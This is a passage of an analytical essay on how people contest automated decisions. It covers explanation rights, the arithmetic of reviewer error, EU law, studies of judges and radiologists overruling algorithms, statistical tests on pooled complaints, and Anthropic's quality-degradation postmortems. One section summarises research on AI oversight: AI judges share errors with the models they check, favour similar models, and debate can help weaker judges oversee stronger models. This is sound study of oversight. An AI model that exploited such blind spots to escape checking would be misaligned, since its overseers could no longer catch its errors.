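They therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. The limit protects privacy and trade secrets, because unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Questions are a poor way to find a clerical error, though. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. She might eventually discover this by asking what ratio the bank would accept, but the bank could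 more simply show her the figure it used.

Complainants may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits better than anyone but doesn't know which ones matter. A doctor knows what to ask, and Huang and Grote suggest that case workers who know the model, the law and the subject could play the same role for complainants.

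### Explanations and the people who can use them

Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in the US in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, but he had received no complaints about his behavior at work since then. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal equal employment agency.

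The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh thinks Behm would probably never have complained if his father had not been a lawyer, because people often don't recognize evidence of unfairness when they have it (*The Right to Explanation*, 2022). Someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score may not know that the employer used it to judge her trustworthiness, or that credit scores are a doubtful guide to trustworthiness.

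Vredenburgh argues that people have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to decision makers and to plan their lives around the rules. She thinks this interest justifies a right to an explanation in institutions that people cannot avoid. In her view, decision makers should outline the relevant rules and give the main reasons for them, and people should have free access to experts who can help.

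One of her examples shows how knowing a rule in outline can help a complainant. An Australian government program spread people's yearly income evenly over the year to find those who had received too much in benefits. Suppose a fruit picker earns 26,000 in six months, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other six. The program would assign her 1,000 for each of the year's 26 two-week periods and conclude that she had hidden 1,000 in every period when she truthfully reported no income. Once the fruit picker knows the method, she can see what went wrong without any expertise.

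A large machine-learning model can't be explained in one sentence, as that method can. Vredenburgh recognizes that a simple explanation may leave out what matters and a detailed one may be useful only to experts. She also thinks tailoring explanations to each person would cost too much. For complex algorithms, she would accept a simpler set of rules that roughly matches the model's behavior. But a person who finds a flaw in those rules can't be sure the model has the same flaw.

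### Warnings for the official

Reviewers and officials may also need help to recognize an error. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, consider people who must act on a system's output but cannot check it independently. They propose that designers provide "defeaters", a philosophical term for information that weakens the case for a belief. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the output is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the system is unreliable in this case.

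Their main example is the Dutch tax agency, which began using an algorithm in 2013 to flag possibly fraudulent applications for benefits. Managers deliberately gave officials as little information as possible, so officials saw only whether the algorithm had flagged an application as suspicious. It wrongly flagged many people with dual nationality, and the affair contributed to the Dutch cabinet's resignation in 2021.

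Invented figures illustrate how an undercutting defeater could have worked. Suppose the algorithm flagged half of fraudulent applications regardless of nationality, but 5% of honest ones from people with only Dutch nationality and 25% of honest ones from people with dual nationality. A flag would be ten times as likely for a fraudulent application as for an honest one in the first group, but only twice as likely in the second. If 1% of applications in each group were fraudulent, the chance that a flagged applicant had committed fraud would be 9% for those with only Dutch nationality and 2% for those with dual nationality. An official who knew this would have had good reason to distrust a flag on an applicant with dual nationality.

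A parent could not have told the official this, because only the agency could compare error rates across groups. She could have supplied a rebutting defeater, such as confirmation from her childcare provider, but the system did not let applicants add information at that stage. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also suggest warning officials when an application is unlike the data the algorithm learned from, or when fraudsters have changed their methods. They acknowledge that more warnings take more time, that officials may weigh them badly, and that designers still have to decide how strong a warning must be before officials see it.

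### How the Arkansas lawyers found the fault

In Arkansas, people in the home-care program could say little more than that their hours had been cut. They had none of the kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues describe. The answers in a person's assessment could be accurate, the state used one algorithm instead of comparing several, and people could not tell from the number of hours what the software had overlooked.

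Legal Aid of Arkansas pursued those complaints. Many clients reported cuts although their condition hadn't changed, which suggested that the new software was the cause. A federal lawsuit then allowed a lawyer to examine the algorithm and question officials and experts under oath. One of the experts was Brant Fries, the researcher who developed the method. His work on one plaintiff's assessment led to the discovery that the software left out diabetes.

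Fries's calculation was the decisive step. He could do it because the method was written down separately from the software and a person could apply it by hand. This step would fail with a neural network that had learned to set hours from past cases, because nobody can work out its answer by hand and no document contains the correct answer. Running the model again would only repeat the fault.

Some tests would still work. If a vendor had installed the wrong version of a neural network, a technician could run the approved version on the same assessment and compare the results without understanding how either version worked. Someone could also change the answer about diabetes and see whether the hours changed. If they didn't, that would justify a closer look. But it would prove little about one client, because even a correct system might ignore diabetes when her other needs already put her in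 the highest category. If the model had learned from records that understated the needs of people with diabetes, there would be no correct version to compare it with. A lawyer would then need other evidence, such as a fresh assessment by an independent nurse.

The lawyer also needed the lawsuit to get the algorithm and the testimony. A client who appealed on her own could have described her needs in detail without learning about the diabetes omission.

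### What the law gives complainants

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement. Where it permits them, Article 22 generally gives people the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. The article gives very little detail on how to contest one.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 27, 2025), the EU's Court of Justice clarified what people can find out about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, but telling her how far different personal data would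 have changed the result might be. If the credit assessor claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the interests on both sides.

The court's suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, which usually cannot show that a decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more broadly. They argue that the right to express a point of view covers overlooked evidence, and that the regulation's requirements for accurate data and few errors support giving people access to their records and to information about disagreement between models. They present this as an interpretation, and the 2025 judgment does not go that far.

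The EU's AI Act adds two rights. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has breached the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring and public benefits, if the decision significantly affects a person and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Both articles were due to apply from August 2, 2026. But an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, so people may find it hard to rely on the right to an explanation before then. Neither article requires anyone to reverse a decision, and a bad result alone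 is not grounds for an Article 85 complaint, which must concern a breach of the Act.

The new Product Liability Directive does more for people who cannot explain what went wrong. It applies to products, including software, placed on the EU market after December 9, 2026. Under Article 10, courts must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. They must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that these are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

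A patient who receives an overdose from an AI-controlled insulin pump may be able to win her claim without identifying the software fault, if she can show that a defect probably existed. The directive does not help someone who was refused a loan, because it covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. Someone who lost care hours might have a claim if she was injured as a result, but she would still need to show that the likely cause was a defective product and not the state's policy.

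### Complaints written with AI

AI tools now help with part of this problem. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints*, guidance for public agencies, notes that chatbots can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words and make it clearer. That could help someone who knows her care is inadequate but finds it hard to write to an official. A chatbot might also ask about her circumstances and suggest which of them matter, as a case worker would. It might have told Behm that a personality test could raise questions of disability discrimination, even if nobody in his family had been a lawyer.

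The same guidance warns that AI-written complaints may contain wrong facts, cite laws that don't clearly apply, or still include placeholder text telling the person to insert information. When a complaint is unclear, it advises agencies to ask the person to explain it in their own words. Ombudsman Western Australia's own complaint form also asks people to describe what happened in their own words, since they have more information about it than the chatbot.

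Better writing can also make reviewing harder. If a chatbot makes every complaint sound equally well founded, a reviewer can no longer treat a specific, well-organized account as a sign that something went wrong. If it also makes complaining easier for people who received correct decisions, the share of justified complaints falls, unless complaints from people who received wrong decisions grow even faster.

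A chatbot cannot supply information that an institution has not disclosed. It can suggest that a borrower ask which debts the lender counted, but it can't see the lender's file. It could have helped Dobbs describe in detail why 32 hours were too few, but it could not have known that her state's software contained a coding error.

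## Who decides when the system outperforms the reviewer

A reviewer has to rule on even a well-prepared complaint, and she makes mistakes too. When the system errs often, a fairly careful reviewer corrects far more decisions than she wrongly overturns. As the system improves, she has fewer errors to correct but still hears from tens of thousands of people who were rightly refused.

### The reviewer's own mistakes

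In the running example of 1,000,000 adverse decisions a year, people contest half of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. Suppose reviewers uphold 90% of the justified complaints and 5% of the unjustified ones.

| Error rate | Errors corrected | Errors created | Wrong decisions before review | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45,000 | 2,250 | 100,000 | 57,250 |
| 1% | 4,500 | 2,475 | 10,000 | 7,975 |
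| 0.1% | 450 | about 2,500 | 1,000 | about 3,050 |

Reviewers create about the same number of errors in every row, because the number of unfounded complaints stays between 45,000 and 50,000. At an error rate of 0.1%, review triples the number of wrong decisions, and about 85% of upheld complaints are unfounded.

Let *a* be the share of justified complaints that reviewers uphold and *b* the share of unfounded ones. With *e*, *s* and *f* as before, reviewers correct a fraction *esa* of all decisions and spoil a fraction (1 − *e*)*fb*. These are equal when

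*e* / (1 − *e*) = (*f* / *s*) × (*b* / *a*)

The right-hand side is (0.05 / 0.5) × (0.05 / 0.9), or 1/180, so the break-even error rate is about 0.55%. Below that rate, review does more harm than good if all mistakes are equally bad. The break-even rate changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55% |
| People contest wrong decisions only twice as often as correct ones | 2.7% |
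| Reviewers uphold only 60% of justified complaints | 0.8% |
| Reviewers uphold only 1% of unfounded complaints | 0.11% |
| One wrongful refusal does as much harm as five wrongful approvals | 0.11% |

The last row matters for decisions like care hours, where a mistaken refusal can leave someone in bed all day and a mistaken approval costs the state some money.

For real reviewers, *a* and *b* would probably change as errors became rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on limiting the volume of AI output that people must check, cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. Without that extra pay, *a* may fall. But a reviewer who knows that errors are rare should ask for better evidence before she upholds a complaint, which lowers *b*. If she reverses a refusal only after finding, say, the same car loan listed twice,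 she will almost never create an error. The break-even rate therefore matters most when a reviewer has no new evidence and relies on her own judgment against the system's.

### When people overrule algorithms

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detention only at 6. Judges overrode it in 18% of all cases and in more than half of those where it recommended detention.

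The researchers compared misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the misconduct they would expect if the algorithm had released the same share. They estimated the missing outcomes much as Arnold and colleagues did in New York, by extending the pattern across judges of different leniency. By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did worse than they would have by flipping a coin. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

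These judges weren't handling complaints, though. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which the defendant joined by video from jail. Most hearings lasted less than five minutes, and the judge usually asked no questions. The results therefore describe people who second-guess a score with almost no input from the person being scored.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI system's probabilities for each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers scored them against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions improved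 diagnoses when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds, sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 60%, and the AI also reports 60%. If the two readings were based on separate evidence, she could reasonably raise her estimate to 69%. If both are reactions to the same shadow, she should stay at 60%. Similarly, when a reviewer rereads the same file the system processed, her agreement with it adds little evidence.

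A meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Better tools may not be enough to change this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect such difficulties: organizations use only AI systems that are very good at their task, so overseers struggle to detect the remaining errors.

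### What only the reviewer knows

The other 10% of the bail judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the weaker judges, and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so Angelova and colleagues think they made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after police arrested a different defendant, out on bail, for a serious violent crime.

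The radiologists' diagnoses, too, improved when they could read the patient's clinical history, including vital signs and lab results, which the AI had not seen. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives errors in the data and unusual facts as reasons to let a judge override a rule. Complainants can point out both, as the borrower with the duplicate car loan and the one who took unpaid leave did.

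Reviewers may also do better simply because the system is bad. Michigan's MiDAS software flagged unemployment claims as fraudulent. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* reports that about 85% of the 40,195 claims the software flagged on its own between 2013 and 2015 were not fraudulent, compared with about 44% when staff worked with it. The essay still argues that individual appeals may not make decisions more accurate. In its hypothetical example, wealthy parents object to their children's correct low exam grades and win undeserved increases, while poorer families with real grievances never appeal.

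Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI help or to the AI alone, because radiologists combined their own information with the AI's so poorly. A complaints office could likewise rerun the system when a complainant corrects a record, and have a person judge anything the system had no way to consider. If the complainant only disagrees with the outcome, and the system has a well-tested track record, the reviewer has little reason to trust their own reading of the same file over the system's. But deferring to the system in such cases would have meant turning away the Arkansas clients, who were right that something was wrong but couldn't say what.

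### When few complaints succeed

A reviewer can avoid introducing errors by always agreeing with the system, and agreeing may also protect her from blame. Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame for a mistake if an algorithm had recommended it.

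Reviewers may also defer because they do not understand the subject. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, quotes US Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical emissions case: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Yet courts have treated human discretion as a safeguard. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges could decide how much weight to give them.

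The share of complaints that reviewers uphold does not show whether they use that discretion. Two hypothetical agencies each make 1,000,000 adverse decisions and receive complaints at the rates in the running example.

| | Accurate system, careful reviewers | Inaccurate system, deferential reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.1% | 10% |
| Complaints | 50,450 | 95,000 |
| Justified complaints | 500 | 50,000 |
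| Share of justified complaints upheld | 90% | 3% |
| Share of unfounded complaints upheld | 1% | 1% |
| Share of all complaints upheld | 1.9% | 2.1% |

Both agencies could announce that 98% of complaints fail and present this as proof of a good system, even though reviewers in the second agency have rejected 48,500 justified complaints. The agencies also receive different numbers of complaints, but an outsider can't infer much from that without knowing how readily people complain.

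Planting files with known errors can help keep reviewers alert, and it would also distinguish the two agencies. An agency could insert an error, such as another person's debt, into each of 200 files it knows to be correct and mix them in with the real complaints. The careful reviewers would uphold about 180 of the 200 planted complaints, and the deferential ones about six. This test can only include errors that somebody already understands, so before the Arkansas lawsuit nobody would have thought to plant a file in which the software had ignored diabetes.

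Deciding cases again independently can catch some errors that nobody has thought of. In the simplest version, a new reviewer decides 1,000 rejected complaints from each agency without seeing the earlier decisions. If she is as accurate as the reviewers in the running example, she will side with the complainant in about 490 of the second agency's files but only about 50 of the first's. Almost all of those 50 will be her own mistakes, because the first agency's system is more accurate than she is. A second new reviewer could check them, and if the two make unrelated mistakes, both will wrongly side with the complainant in only two or three of the first agency's 1,000 files.

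*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends building similar checks into everyday work. Reviewers would record their own judgment before seeing the system's recommendation, then explain why they agree or disagree with it. Auditors would examine a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the system. Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies based on whether they have audited their AI tools against set standards, rather than on the agencies' expertise.

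### Checking one AI with another

An agency could also use a second AI system to review the first. The second system would read the last of 50,450 files as closely as the first file, but it would catch few errors if it tended to make the same mistakes as the system it was checking.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from three companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) to pick the better of two answers. On one set of 400 pairs, the models were right 91 to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means the models always err on the same pairs.

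Suppose a decider and a reviewer are each wrong in 8% of cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, of cases. With a correlation of *ρ*,

share of cases where both are wrong = 0.08² + *ρ* × 0.08 × 0.92

This comes to 4.8% when *ρ* is 0.56. The reviewer would then also be wrong in about 60% of the cases where the decider is wrong, so it would catch about 40% of the errors instead of 92%. A real review might do better, because the complainant may provide evidence the decider never had.

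*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in a much larger group of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while wrong answers picked at random would match one third of the time. More accurate models had more overlap in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

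Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found this trend in 130 models and showed that AI judges favor models similar to themselves. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but 67% of a more accurate Llama model's.

Rejected applicants can get an informal second look by applying elsewhere, but shared errors could also weaken that. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If every employer had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so shared errors explain only part of the difference.

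Correlations between predictions are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. Part of this correlation must come from shared bad luck. If two perfect forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 0.7 even though, like the calibrated lender, neither misread the evidence.

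Using a wider range of models helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group of *n* models is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

By this formula, the three strong models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, while a group of 11 that includes five small, weaker ones is equivalent to 3.8. But a majority vote of the 11 was right slightly less often (91.5% against 93.3%). Changing the type of AI may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

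### Arguments for a weaker judge

AI could instead supply arguments that help a reviewer who knows less than the system. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model solve coding and logic problems and a weaker one judge whether each solution was correct. The solver argued its case, and in some trials a critic could also object. The critic helped in three of the five model pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit. The researchers warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

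An AI critic could do the same for a vague complaint such as "my hours are too few". It could read the file and point the reviewer to a diagnosis that the system had apparently ignored.

Human judges can also benefit from hearing two sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims about unfamiliar scientific topics. Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while an exchange with a single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not help. Participants chose between two claims, so 58% is only slightly better than guessing, although the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setup, debate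 raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, a fall that could be due to chance.

### The value of a hearing

This arithmetic leaves out the value of a hearing to someone who was correctly refused. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people judge an authority not only by its accuracy but also by whether it follows rules they recognize, gives reasons they can understand and lets them challenge what it does. Abiri draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people are more willing to accept unfavorable decisions when authorities explain them clearly and treat people with respect. A system could therefore be right 999 times out of 1,000 and still seem arbitrary to the people it refuses.

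On this view, Dobbs should be able to tell someone what 32 hours of care would mean for her day, and get an answer, even if 32 were the correct figure. A reviewer who listens and explains without changing the decision creates no errors. An agency could therefore offer this to everyone who complains, however accurate its system became, though it would still have to pay people to listen.

Abiri also wants challenges to lead to real remedies, and people would soon realize that a hearing was pointless if it could never change anything. The reviewer therefore needs the power to reverse a decision. Agencies could limit the damage from her mistakes by letting her do so only when a complainant has produced evidence that someone can check, though this would again exclude people who know only that something is wrong.

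A respectful hearing can make errors harder to find. If respectful treatment makes people more willing to accept correct refusals, it probably makes them more willing to accept mistaken ones too. Some people with justified complaints will then be satisfied and not appeal further. An agency that judged its hearings by how satisfied people were could see its scores rise while it corrected fewer errors.

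## What many vague complaints show together

A reviewer who accepted only evidence she could check would have rejected each of the Arkansas clients' complaints on its own, but together the complaints led the lawyers to suspect the software.

### A fault in the running example

When the system in the running example gets 0.1% of its 1,000,000 adverse decisions wrong, the agency receives 50,450 complaints, of which one in 101 is justified. If a software fault makes another 1,000 of these decisions wrong, half of the people affected complain, instead of the 5% who would have complained if the decisions had been correct. That is 500 complaints instead of 50, so the total rises by 450.

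If people complain independently of one another, the yearly total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 220. A rise of 450 is about two standard deviations, and chance would produce a rise that large in roughly one year in fifty. An agency that tracks dozens of such totals will regularly see rises of this size, so it has little reason to investigate this one.

The result is different if the same fault affects only an identifiable group of 10,000 people, such as those with diabetes. The agency would normally expect about 500 complaints from them, with a standard deviation of about 22. Another 450 is roughly twenty standard deviations, far more than chance would plausibly produce. About 53% of the group's complaints are now justified, compared with 1% elsewhere. The reviewer therefore has a good reason to open the file of a man with diabetes who writes only that his hours are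 too few, even though his complaint gives her no new evidence.

If people become slightly quicker to complain, as visitors to Chatbot Arena did, and contest 6% of correct decisions instead of 5%, the agency receives about 10,000 more complaints. That is 22 times as many as the fault adds, so an agency that watches only the total will not notice a fault spread across everyone. A news story or an easier online form could have the same effect, because real complaints are not independent. The smaller group still stands out, because the agency would expect about 600 complaints from it at the new rate and would get about 1,040. The rise affects everybody, so the agency can allow for it by comparing the group with everyone else.

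### Testing complaints as they arrive

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, turned this comparison into a statistical test that an organization can run as complaints come in. The organization lists the groups it wants to watch, which may overlap (for example, women, people under 25, and women under 25). For each group it needs *m*, the group's share of everyone who could complain. It also chooses a factor β, such as 2, and looks for groups whose share of the complaints exceeds β*m*.

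The main version of the test works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the next complaint will come from that group. Let *x* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let λ, between 0 and 1, be the size of the bet. Each complaint multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(*x* − β*m*). The researchers track the logarithm of the stake, ω, so that the multiplications become a running sum:

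ω after the complaint = ω before it + ln(1 + λ(*x* − β*m*))

A rule adjusts λ using only the complaints received so far, and bets more on a group that keeps turning up.

Suppose young men are 10% of vaccine recipients, β is 2 and λ stays at 0.5. A report about a young man multiplies the stake by 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. If 20% of the reports are about young men, the gambler breaks even on average, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If half the reports are about young men, every two reports multiply the stake by about 1.26.

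The test raises an alarm for a group when

ω ≥ ln(*N* / α)

where *N* is the number of groups and α is the chance of a false alarm that the organization will accept. With 29 groups and an α of 10%, the stake has to reach 290, which takes about 50 reports in the example. A gambler in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever multiplying her stake by 290, so the chance of a false alarm in any of the 29 groups is at most 10%. That limit holds however long the test runs. An organization can therefore check after every complaint, whereas with an ordinary test each extra look adds to the risk of a false alarm.

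In the running example, the group of 10,000 is 1% of the population and files 1.9% of the complaints once the fault appears. With 100 groups, an α of 10% and a β of 1.2, the test would need at least about 4,200 complaints, roughly a month's worth. Background complaints dilute the signal, so although the group's error rate is about fifty times the average, its share of the complaints is less than twice its share of the population.

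### Groups that complain more or less than others

An alarm means only that a group complains more than its size would suggest. To conclude that the group also suffers more harm, the organization has to assume something about how readily people complain. Dai and colleagues divide the number of complaints by the number of actual harms, for the group and for everyone. If the group's ratio is at most *h* times the overall ratio, then

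group's rate of harm / average rate of harm ≥ β / *h*

For example, if a group's share of complaints is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, and *h* is at most 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

Nobody can work out *h* from the complaints alone. If the 10,000 people in the running example contested 9.5% of correct decisions instead of 5%, they would file about 950 complaints even if there were no fault. The opposite problem, a missed fault, is harder to notice. If these people complained half as readily as everyone else, about correct and wrong decisions alike, the fault would raise their complaints from about 250 to about 480, still below the roughly 500 that the agency expects from a group of that size. The test would raise no alarm, although one in ten of their decisions was wrong. An agency that compared the group's complaints with its earlier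 ones would notice the jump, unless the fault had been there from the start.

### Vaccines and mortgages

The researchers tried the test on reports from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts voluntary reports from patients and requires reports from manufacturers and health professionals. They selected reports about COVID-19 vaccines that mentioned myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and went through them in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by sex and age. With a β of 2, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. With a β of 3, the first alarm came after 80 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected group.

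The researchers ran this test after the fact, knowing which illness to look for. They suggest that case studies doctors published in early 2021 could have prompted an administrator to look for myocarditis at the time.

Mortgages were harder, because many refused applicants would presumably have no valid complaint. Dai and colleagues had no actual complaints, so they simulated them from US data on 2019 applications to three of the largest lenders. They used about 183,000 refused applicants, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and tried three patterns of complaining.

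| Who complains | Complaints before the first alarm (β = 1.2) | Complaints before the first alarm (β = 1.8) | Flagged group's rate of harm, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 16,425 | 1.70 to 1.98 |
| Everyone who was refused | 519 | 9,977 | 1.65 to 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 4,629 | 1.65 to 1.76 |

The figures are averages over 100 random orderings of the complaints. In the slowest case, one ordering produced no alarm within 40,000 complaints.

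In the middle row, people complain whether or not their finances were healthy, so a single complaint gives no evidence of whether the refusal was harmful. The test still found groups whose financially healthy members were refused about 65% more often than average. This worked because, in this data, groups with many refusals overall also had many refusals of financially healthy people. Lenders consider more than the debt-to-income ratio, so a healthy ratio doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong on the evidence. The test therefore found a disparity that the lenders would have to explain.

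A simpler and quicker version of the test, which only counts complaints and uses an approximate threshold, was less reliable. In one setting it flagged a group after 271 complaints on average, but the groups it flagged suffered harm only 1.05 times as often as everyone else.

The method requires somebody to name the harm in advance, know who could have complained, and record the trait that the affected people share. That trait can be demographic or something else, such as the batch of a medicine, which Dai and colleagues mention. For software it could be the version, the office or the date. In Arkansas the useful trait was a diagnosis of diabetes or cerebral palsy. For the Post Office's Dalmellington bug, it was whether the branch had an outreach service. Both organizations had this information, but a subpostmaster could see only her own branch's accounts.

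### Rare harms and common ones

Two drug safety cases show what reports can and cannot reveal. In 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, to babies born with severely shortened limbs. Such births are normally so rare that a few in one clinic were alarming. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on the market for five years, until its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those taking a placebo. Many people who took Vioxx were older and had arthritis, so when one of them had a heart attack, the family and doctor had little reason to suspect the drug.

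Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people take each of two drugs, and each drug harms 100 of them. The first drug causes a condition that would normally affect one of its users, so cases rise from 1 to about 101. The second causes heart attacks, and 10,000 of its users would have had one anyway. Even if doctors reported every heart attack, the rise from 10,000 to 10,100 would be one standard deviation of the variation expected by chance, and in practice they would report few of them as side effects.

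Most wrong refusals are like the heart attacks, because a wrongly refused applicant gets the same letter as thousands of people who were rightly refused. A letter telling a man that his benefit has stopped because he is dead is more like the birth defects. If ten living people receive one, the agency can tell without statistics that something has gone wrong.

### Two episodes at Anthropic

Twice, users of Anthropic's Claude complained for weeks before the company found out what was wrong.

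Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the first episode. From early August 2025, users reported that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback and opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. It eventually found three faults in the systems that run the models:

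- From August 5, some requests to one model, Sonnet 4, went to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first. A routine change on August 29 in how Anthropic spread the traffic raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.
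- From August 25, a misconfiguration occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious mistakes in computer code.
- A change deployed on August 25 or 26 exposed a fault in the software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips. Claude writes by choosing among likely next words, and this fault sometimes removed the likeliest one. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

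Anthropic's own tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from freely reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic. Anthropic admitted that it had no clear way to link the complaints it saw online to its recent changes. It said users helped it isolate the faults by reporting specific changes, examples of odd behavior and patterns across different uses. Complaints about an older model, Opus 3, matched the chip fault that engineers had already found in another model, and Anthropic undid the change for Opus 3 too.

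The second episode, in March and April 2026, concerned Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The complaints were often vague. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quoted a user who called the tool "superficial and stupid", and another who couldn't tell whether Anthropic had weakened it or whether it was struggling with several tasks in one long conversation. Many suspected the company of saving money. Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response.

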